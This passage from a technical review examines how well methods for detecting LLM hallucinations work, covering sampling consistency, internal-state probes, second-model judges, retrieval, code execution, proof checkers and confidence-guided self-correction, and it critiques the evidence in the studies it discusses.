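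The evidence is weaker than that name suggests. GPT-4o gave only 47 answers that Chauhan counted as right, so the margins of error are wide, and only 4 of the 13 scores are clearly below chance. Chauhan identified right answers using a list of phrases such as "I don't know" and "no definitive answer", so a reply that rejected the question's premise in other words would have counted as a fabrication.

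The right answers in this test are also unusual, because all of them admit ignorance. An AUROC of 0.331 means that P(True) was usually higher for an invented answer than for an admission of ignorance. This is a serious flaw in P(True), but readers can already distinguish those two kinds of reply by their wording. The wording doesn't reveal whether a confident answer is invented or true, and this test can't show whether P(True) does, because a set of unanswerable questions has no confident true answers.

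Chauhan attributes the failure to fabrications that the models repeat with confidence, and classes 62% of Llama's answers, 72% of GPT-4o's and 71% of Gemini's as "entrenched", meaning high in both agreement and token confidence. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the agreement score only checked whether the replies matched word for word. Every answer scored zero, and the cut-off put all of them in the high-agreement half. The GPT-4o and Gemini percentages therefore measure only token confidence, and only Llama's 62% is evidence that a model repeated its fabrications.

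Llama's internal states contained slightly more information than its output about whether its answers were right. Chauhan trained a probe on each of four of the model's 32 layers, using labelled TriviaQA answers, and the probes had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74 on other TriviaQA answers. On the unanswerable questions, the AUROC fell to 0.43 for the final layer and 0.63 for layer 8. After correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.73. This signal is weak and based on very little data, since Llama gave only 36 right answers on this set.

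Chauhan's experiments cover only short answers from models released in 2024 and 2025, and Tan and colleagues tested only models from 2024. Newer models may handle unanswerable questions better. Two models from 2026 did well overall on a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues that included unknowable questions, but the test's Brier scores measure stated confidence, not how often a model repeats the same wrong answer.

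### Why a model settles on a wrong answer

Common misconceptions are an obvious source of repeated errors. If many people have written the same false claim, a model trained on their text is likely to assign it a high probability. Tan and colleagues mention this explanation and another, biases from later training on example answers, but leave the question open.

A comparison of Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B suggests that widespread misconceptions don't explain all self-consistent errors. Two models trained on much the same web text should both learn a widespread misconception, yet the Llama model shared fewer than a tenth of the Qwen model's self-consistent errors. However, the Llama model has five times as many parameters, so it may have learned more of the corrections to these misconceptions. Comparing two models of the same size would be a better test.

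Outdated training text also causes these errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was, and it answered "Joe Biden". The answer was correct when the training text was written but out of date by the time they asked. A second model with a similar training cutoff would probably give the same answer.

Chauhan suggests a different explanation for repeated errors about obscure people. PopQA builds its questions from templates, such as "What is X's occupation?" When a model has no information about the person, it may give the most common answer for that template, such as "politician", every time. Chauhan did not test this explanation directly. For subjects with at most 100 Wikipedia views a month, about 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini had high agreement and high token confidence. For Llama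 it was 13%, though another 28% had high agreement and low token confidence. These shares again include right answers.

If Chauhan is right, a model's answers don't always vary when it lacks information. Manakul and colleagues assumed they would, arguing that a model with no information about John Smith gives many professions similar probabilities. But some professions are more common than others, and a model can learn which is most common among people in an encyclopedia. Always giving that profession is a sensible strategy when the model has to guess, and it defeats any detector that depends on guesses being different.

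A false document in the prompt can also make a model's errors consistent. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The share of correct answers varied widely across questions when the models saw no passage, but it was close to zero for many questions when they saw a false one. Some questions went from mostly correct answers to mostly wrong ones, and the models' token-level uncertainty on these questions stayed low.

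### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The errors discussed so far mostly involve a model that lacks the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studies errors on questions that the same model can answer correctly. It tests three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which is based on search queries.

They first established what each model knew. They asked it each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, using greedy decoding once and random sampling five times. The model counted as knowing the answer if all six replies matched the answer key, and as not knowing it if none did. All six matched for about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the others. Only 3% to 5% of questions had some replies that matched and some that didn't.

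They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, and others imitated a nervous user. One contained typing errors and a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. A fourth group were realistic requests, which human annotators rated as neutral. Now 4% to 14% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

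The wording may not explain the whole effect, because the new prompts also contained only one worked example instead of three. The scoring also required an answer to match the answer key exactly, but when the researchers read 40 of the answers marked as wrong, only one was essentially right.

To check that the models really had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues tried to bring it out by changing the internal states. They averaged the states for right answers (F) and for wrong answers (H), and added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering:

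new state = old state + α(F − H)

The method adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This difference supports the division of questions into known and unknown, although the method left most errors in both groups uncorrected.

Simhi and colleagues also sort errors into four types, by knowledge and certainty. They focus mainly on errors where the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. They report that these occur in 9% to 43% of cases, presumably meaning errors on known questions, and that they affect both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Methods for reducing hallucination that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on these errors. A probe trained specifically to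 detect them did better than the existing methods, but only by 1% to 5%.

Here the model contains the right answer, unlike in the mayor example, and gives it in response to another prompt. A detector might therefore catch the error by prompting the model with several versions of the question instead of repeating the same prompt.

The results suggest that rewording the prompt would expose some of these errors. The researchers tested the same model with two groups of prompts, on questions it was otherwise able to answer. Of the questions it got wrong under at least one group, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. But they also found that errors made with high certainty were more consistent across prompts than other errors, so rewording would expose fewer of them.

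Kim and colleagues would call these errors semantic illusions. Detectors based on uncertainty gave this type the lowest average suspicion score. Simhi and colleagues' results help explain why, because one can't tell from a model's confident answer that it would answer differently if the question were reworded.

A second model may also help catch these errors. For each pair of models, Simhi and colleagues took the questions that both models had the knowledge to answer but at least one got wrong. Both models were wrong on only 9% to 16% of these questions.

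### False claims that follow a false claim

In a long answer, an early error becomes part of the text that the model continues. If a biography gives the wrong university, the next sentence may name a professor who taught there. The preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines how often false claims follow one another in this way and whether the model's uncertainty reveals them.

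Four Qwen3 models wrote long answers on 401 topics, and the language model Claude checked each claim by searching the web. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was false after a true one and after a false one. The table covers only answers that contain both true and false claims, because including all answers would mix easy topics with hard ones.

| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
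|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Both percentages fall as the models get larger, although the ratio between them rises, and Chakrabarti takes that as a sign that larger models are less reliable. The largest of these models makes a false claim less often after an error (50%) than the smallest does after a true claim (74%).

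The other result behind the title has the same problem. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made false claims about 11% of the time at the start of an answer and about 28% of the time by the end, an increase of 153%. The smallest version went from 63% to about 72%, an increase of only 14%. Larger models' error rates grow by a larger factor because they start so low, but these models are still far more accurate at the end.

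It's also hard to tell from the ratios whether one false claim causes the next. Even within a single answer, difficult claims may come in groups, such as several dates from a poorly documented period of someone's life, and the model might get each one wrong independently.

Chakrabarti's explanation for why confidence might miss the later errors compares the model's next-token probabilities, p_M, with those of a larger model, p_O, which stands in for the truth. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

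δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Averaging over tokens drawn from the smaller model's probabilities gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is large if the smaller model overrates the tokens it is likely to choose. The second term, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is large if the disagreement varies greatly among the possible tokens.

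Suppose the smaller model gives two dates a probability of 50% each, while the larger one gives them 80% and 20%. Then δ is −0.47 for the first date and 0.92 for the second. The average is 0.22, so the squared bias is 0.05, and the variance is 0.48. Nearly all the disagreement is variance, because the smaller model is equally likely to choose either date, while the larger one gives them very different probabilities. In Chakrabarti's measurements, the variance made up 31% of the total for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% for the one with 14 billion.

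Chakrabarti argues that a detector that uses only the smaller model can't observe this variance. In the example, the smaller model's entropy is 0.69 nats, and it would still be 0.69 if the larger model also gave each date 50% and the two models agreed. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to the bias, which also depends on the larger model. The formula doesn't show how closely the variance or the bias follows the smaller model's uncertainty in practice.

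In practice, all three rose together at the first false claim. The smaller model's entropy then lost half of its rise in less than one token, while the standard deviation of δ took three to five. This supports the idea that a model's uncertainty fades before its disagreement with the larger model, although only by a few tokens. Chakrabarti found the same order when using DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, as the stand-in for truth.

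An intervention gives more direct evidence of a causal link. When the larger model gave a token a high probability and the smaller one gave it a lower one, a program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for the next two tokens so that the variance fell and the average disagreement stayed the same. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. But Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the models had only about 20 answers each. The larger model also had to run alongside the smaller one, so a reference-free method couldn't do this alone. Chakrabarti calls the result an upper limit on what such a program could achieve.

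Chakrabarti tested detection with semantic entropy. For each false claim, a language-inference model judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score is the entropy of the answers' distribution across these three groups. False claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28% to 34% lower on average than the first one in a series. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. These lower-scoring errors were also more common, with 10,900 of them across the four models compared with 2,858 first ones.

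This way of computing the score may explain part of the drop. Suppose the first false claim is that a woman studied at a certain university, and the next one names her supervisor there. If none of the other 25 answers mentions a supervisor, they all belong in the "neither" group, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. Later claims in a series are probably more likely to concern details that the other answers leave out. A detector that counted missing support as suspicious, as SelfCheckGPT does, might flag them.

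How many false claims a detector catches depends on how their scores compare with those of true claims. Chakrabarti reports averages only for false claims, so the lower average does not establish a lower detection rate. If true claims in the same part of an answer also score about 30% lower, semantic entropy may separate true from false there as well as it does at the first error.

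## Do internal states, second models or outside evidence close the gap?

Comparing a model's answers with one another can't expose errors that the model repeats every time, so a detector needs another source of information. The model's internal states may contain facts that never appear in its output, but they contain no information about events after training. A second model may catch some of the repeated errors because it learned from partly different text. Documents, programs and proof checkers can add the most information because they don't depend on what a language model has learned.

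### Evidence that models encode more than they state

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that simple probes could separate true statements from false ones in sufficiently large models, and they supported this with causal evidence.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of an answer that carries information about whether it is correct. Many earlier probes used the model's internal states at the end of the answer, but Orgad and colleagues used those at the words that directly answer the question, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on trivia rose only from 0.81 to 0.83.

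A probe placed at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama on trivia. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be whether the model usually gets such questions right rather than whether this particular answer is true.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed this shortcut by comparing answers to the same question. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some score, as

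K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. A probe of the models' internal states had an average K 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3.

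One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, token probability ranked the right answer higher in three, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Across all the questions, the probe ranked a right answer that the model had never produced above every wrong one in 9% of cases.

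This is encouraging, because no amount of sampling would have found those answers. But the probe scored "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so a detector that flagged everything below 0.5 would have rejected both. K compares answers to the same question, whereas a detector usually has to accept or reject a single answer. Choosing among the samples was also hard. At least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44.3% of the questions, but the one with the highest probe score was right for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's greedy answers.

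### What else a probe might detect

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on statements about several topics and tested them on other topics. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When the researchers added "not" to these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%. A probe completely unaffected by the "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly failed to account for it. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

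More training examples might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper one. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on such data as one that detects truth. The two probes would differ on true statements that contradict popular misconceptions, which are among the errors that models repeat.

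One method avoids labels altogether. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe p on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, by minimizing the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers they tested, the probes had learned only which statements contained a negation. Consistency can't single out truth, because "true and commonly believed" and its negation also have probabilities that add up to 1.

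Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) attributes this to the directions that probes learn. If w₁ is the list of weights for one task and w₂ the list for another, and they are orthogonal (w₁·w₂ = 0), then

w₁·(h + c w₂) = w₁·h

Moving the internal state h along the second task's truth direction leaves the first probe's score unchanged. Some tasks overlap, and probes transfer better between them.

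*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statements, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored 0.28 on those statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the domains worked on each of them. This doesn't prove that the model has one general representation of truth. If two orthogonal weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, each work on one task, a probe with weights w₁ + w₂ can work on both by combining unrelated signals. Testing for a general representation requires checking whether the probe also works on a domain left out of its training.

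Even a change of format can make a probe less reliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a comparison of eight earlier probes, notes that one trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat. Other detectors use attention, the weights with which a network passes information between tokens, and their signal can reverse between settings. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found that hallucinations went with narrowly concentrated attention on one benchmark and widely spread attention on a medical one, so someone has to label answers from each setting to establish which pattern suggests hallucination. The same paper found that controlling for text length lowered AUROC by as much as 0.28.

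### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject. A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near the city's. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no such association to draw on.

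They separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the network produces its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, they called the error "associated". Otherwise, they called it "unassociated". Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

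| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detected unassociated errors slightly better than token probability did. A detector can therefore score well on these errors just by recognizing obscure subjects, which doesn't help with well-known ones. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors, which are harder to detect, and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors thus made up about three in ten errors on the most popular subjects, compared with about one in a hundred on the least popular.

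The sorting rule accounts for some of the difference. It selects errors that depend on the subject more than the average right answer does, so a detector based on that dependence was bound to do badly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but the rule doesn't directly explain the results for token probability or the last token. The best probe's 0.69 is also better than guessing, so these errors don't completely overlap with right answers.

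They then trained the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Gekhman et al. and Cheang et al. both tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on facts from the same database, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why their conclusions differ. But they made different comparisons, and a probe can rank the answers to one question well, as with the Volvo bus, without giving scores that can be compared across questions.

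Researchers could test whether a probe detects truth or association by using pairs of questions where the right answer to one is a plausible wrong answer to the other. For example, Obama was born in Honolulu and taught law in Chicago. (Cheang and colleagues give as a correct statement that he studied in Chicago, which is false.) Researchers could collect many such pairs, keep those where the model consistently gives the wrong city for one question, and train the probe only on other kinds of question. A probe that detects truth should rank Honolulu first for Obama's birthplace and Chicago first for where he taught, while one that detects association with Obama should rank Chicago first for both.

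*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports this design. If a probe is trained only on cases where the true answer is also the one the model was told to give, we can't tell whether it has learned to detect the truth or the instructed answer. A probe trained on data where the two differed recovered the truth perfectly from one model's final layer. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

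The experiment should also test whether one threshold works for all the questions, since a detector needs one. Levinstein and Herrmann would add a test of whether the model uses the information when it answers. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. A detector needs only accuracy, so it doesn't have to pass this added test. Even a detector with a perfect result would miss the mayor's resignation, because the model has no trace of it.

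### Second models and shared mistakes

A judge can catch a wrong answer only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. A judge with the same accuracy answers all 1,000 questions and accepts the model's answers that match its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 40 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to half of these, the judge accepts 20 false answers and 640 true ones, so about 3% of the accepted answers are false.

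Suppose instead that both are wrong on 150 questions and give the same wrong answer to 120 of them. The judge then accepts 120 false answers and 750 true ones, so the false share of accepted answers rises to 13.8%. This judge agrees with the first model 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the independent judge, so someone without an answer key might well prefer it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The strongest available model, or a model related to the one that wrote the answer, may therefore make the same mistakes as the writer when used as a judge.

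Accurate models may also agree because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to allow for this. Each model answers every question five times, and the other models provide an estimate h of how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If models i and j are wrong independently with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the expected share of matching errors, among cases where at least one is wrong, is

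h × pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

If each is wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.5, this is about 9%. A much higher share would suggest that the two models have something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions. That would help explain the errors, but a judge that picks the same wrong option will accept the error whatever the cause.

A panel of models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no items about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 (5.7%). If the models had equal error rates and erred independently, each would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors. Hard items could explain some of the overlap, but a detector that accepted unanimous answers would miss all 172 errors.

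*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and describes the three as effectively "a single oracle with noise". That description is too strong if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1, because the shared outcome alone can produce a high correlation. For example, if half the events happen and two people independently choose forecasts at random between 15% and 85%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86.

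The overlap can be much smaller for free-form answers, as it was for the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues compared. A date can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer, so a second model is probably more useful for checking dates.

Judges also have biases unrelated to their factual knowledge. They often favour longer answers, and when comparing two answers they may favour one for its position. They can also favour text that resembles their own, much as Prism-src scored the "powerful cat" above the correct translation. Such a judge may reject a true answer for its style even if it has learned the relevant fact.

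### Retrieval

To check who is mayor, a program can search for recent documents and have a language model compare them with the answer. If the town's website lists Ruiz's former deputy as mayor, the comparison exposes an error that the original model could not have detected. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding outside checks like this because internal states alone are not reliable enough. Alansari and Luqman find that retrieval is effective against factual errors but extremely sensitive to the quality of the sources.

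The search may return an old page that still lists Ruiz. For a popular misconception, it may return the same pages the model learned it from, which provide no independent check. The model can also misread a good source, for example by treating "Ruiz will remain mayor until June" as evidence that she is mayor in September.

These problems compound. Suppose a search finds a relevant document for 80% of claims, the document is right 95% of the time, and the model interprets it correctly 95% of the time. If these steps are independent, all three succeed for only about 72% of claims (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95).

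Many claims can't be checked against a document because none is available. What a particular person had for lunch usually goes unrecorded, and most people's birthdays aren't public. How to treat an unsupported claim therefore depends on how complete the source is. A citation is probably false if its title is missing from a nearly complete index of publications, but the absence of a private person's birthday from the web is almost no evidence about whether a proposed date is right.

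Search also doesn't remove the need for good confidence scores. Yona and colleagues point out that a model needs a measure of its uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. If it searches only when uncertain, it will repeat a confident error without looking anything up. It may also discard a correct document because its own wrong answer has a higher score. Searching for every claim could avoid the first problem, but it would require many more searches.

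### Labels, programs and proof checkers

A label shows only whether the claim it describes is true, and only if the annotator was right and the facts haven't changed since. The results on probes suggest that detectors trained on labels often fail on new kinds of question. If annotators share a popular misconception, the detector will learn to accept it.

Running code can settle claims about calculations. A short program can count the single D in "DEEPSEEK" or multiply 17 by 24, and its result doesn't depend on how confident the model was in a different answer. But the same model often writes the program, and if it misunderstands the question, the program may correctly calculate the wrong thing.

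Tests of generated code also check only the inputs they cover. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000, but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. If a model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. A calculation from a data table can be no more accurate than the table.

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. In a system such as Lean, the user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the checker has a bug, an invalid proof can't pass, no matter how persuasive it looks to a human reader or a language model.

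The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean what the user intended. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that results never go below zero, which makes 0 − 1 equal to 0. It will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n. The proof is valid, but a model that reported this as a result about ordinary subtraction would be wrong. The checker can't compare the formal statement with the informal one, so someone has to do that separately.

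Most factual claims have no proof of this kind. The axioms of mathematics don't determine who is mayor, for example. If a user added "Ana Ruiz is mayor" as an assumption, the checker would accept whatever follows from it, even if she had resigned.

### Errors reached and missed

| Addition | Errors it can newly reach | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal states | Wrong answers where the model encodes the right one; many guesses about obscure subjects | Facts absent from training; many errors based on familiar associations; errors on new kinds of task |
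| Second model | Errors that it does not share, including some that the first model always repeats | Common misconceptions; events after both models' training; errors hidden by its biases |
| Retrieval | Outdated claims, invented references and misconceptions that a good source corrects | Claims no source covers; errors in the source; misread evidence; confident errors that trigger no search |
| Labelled answers | Errors in the labelled claims, and similar errors elsewhere | Unfamiliar kinds of error; mistakes shared by the annotators; facts that have changed |
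| Code execution | Wrong calculations and counts; programs that fail a test | Untested inputs; a misunderstood question; wrong data |
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the informal one; false assumptions; most claims about the world |

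## What refinement guided by confidence can and cannot repair

Refinement means changing an output after a check. The system has to find the error and then, unless it deletes the claim, produce a true replacement, and it can fail at either step. For example, a detector can flag a wrong date without supplying the right one. Without outside information, the replacement has to come from the model.

Either finding an error or correcting it can be the harder task. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models were bad at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could correct them when given the location. With recalled facts, correction can be harder. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which shows that it was guessing, but it may have been unable to produce the right one.

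### Fixing errors without spoiling right answers

The model in the earlier example knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions, guesses on 20 and gives the same wrong answer every time to 10. Suppose it reviews all its answers, and the review prompt leads it to correct 5 of its guesses but also to replace 3 right answers with wrong ones. Errors fall from 30 to 28, and the 10 repeated errors remain.

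Checking for agreement first would improve this result. If the model reviewed only the answers that varied between samples, it would leave the 70 right ones alone, and errors would fall to 25. Those 25 would still include the 10 repeated errors, because the model would not review them.

More generally, let e be the error rate before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review reduces errors only if

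f × e > s × (1 − e)

A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so if refinement spoils 1% of the right answers, that cancels out fixing 19% of the wrong ones. A more accurate model therefore has to be better at leaving right answers unchanged.

### Rewriting the doubtful parts

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao et al., 2023) used confidence to choose which details of a text to check. GPT-3.5 wrote an article one sentence at a time and listed the names, dates and other key details in each sentence. A program scored each detail by the probability of its least likely token. For each low-scoring detail, the model wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida, and answered it using passages from a web search. If a detail failed the check, the model used those passages to rewrite the sentence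 before writing the next one.

Refinement reduced the share of sentences with false information from 47.5% to 14.5%, measured on the first five sentences about each of 150 topics. Much of this improvement came from the web search. When the model answered the questions from memory, it found only 46% of the false details, compared with 88% with the search. Even these figures come from a test that checked every detail, so they don't account for the confident errors that a probability filter would have skipped.

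Correction failed more often than detection. With the search, the model found 86% of the false sentences, but rewriting repaired only 58% of those it had correctly flagged. Rewriting also introduced errors into 3% of the true sentences that the model had wrongly flagged. In some sentences with several errors, the model fixed only one. In another case, it had written that a "Harry S. Kennedy" was the 35th president of the United States. The rewritten sentence correctly named John F. Kennedy, but was no longer about the subject of the article.

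Finding 86% of the false sentences and repairing 58% of those would remove about half of the errors, but the full procedure removed 69%, probably because the model corrected each sentence before writing the next. Varshney and colleagues found that a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier one was, so an early correction may prevent later errors.

### Asking the model to criticize itself

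In a simpler procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using the review. Several early studies reported that this improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. They repeated the tests with and without the key, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

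| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 91.5 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, everyday knowledge | 84.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
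| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

The answer key makes even random changes look useful, because the model can only gain by trying again. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so trying two of the other four at random after a wrong answer would find the right one half the time. With the key, GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers, only slightly more.

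Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row, but some of the drops are too small to mean much. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per task, so GPT-4 Turbo's drops amount to two or three questions. The drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are much too large to be due to chance.

The review prompt may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. In CommonSenseQA the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, and Huang, Chen and colleagues suspect that asking for a review pushes the model towards one of them. Accuracy also fell with other wordings of the prompt, though by different amounts. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise found that models became less accurate when someone challenged their answers. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) surveys work on self-correction and describes research that attributes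 failed self-correction to models' inability to find mistakes reliably, even in simple and unambiguous cases.

Some apparent gains from self-criticism came from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model had to write text that used a set of required concepts. In the original study, feedback raised its score from 44% to 67%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any feedback, and the same feedback then lowered its score to 75.1%.

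### When checking is easier than answering

These results suggest that a model checking its own answer needs some advantage it didn't have when it wrote the answer. Many problems provide one. It is hard to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but easy to multiply 89 by 97 and confirm that they work. A model that can't reliably find such an answer may still recognize it.

A program can also check some arithmetic answers in reverse. Suppose a model is asked the cost of 24 tickets at £17 each and answers £398. The program can hide the number of tickets and ask the model how many £17 tickets someone can buy for exactly £398. The result isn't a whole number, so the answer must be wrong. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes earlier methods of this kind. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) reports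 that a prompting method can identify and correct wrong answers without outside feedback. Its test problems are short, averaging 52 words, and their answers are usually numbers or names, so the paper doesn't show that a general request for criticism works.

A stranger's birthday offers no such advantage, because judging a proposed date takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

Not every factual task is like this, however. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that a model could often answer a question about one item after getting that item wrong in a list. Their method has four steps:

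1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft wherever the new answers conflict with it.

In one example, a model includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list omits her. Only about 17% of the names in such lists from the open model Llama 65B were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Each individual question has the model recall a city from a name instead of names from a city.

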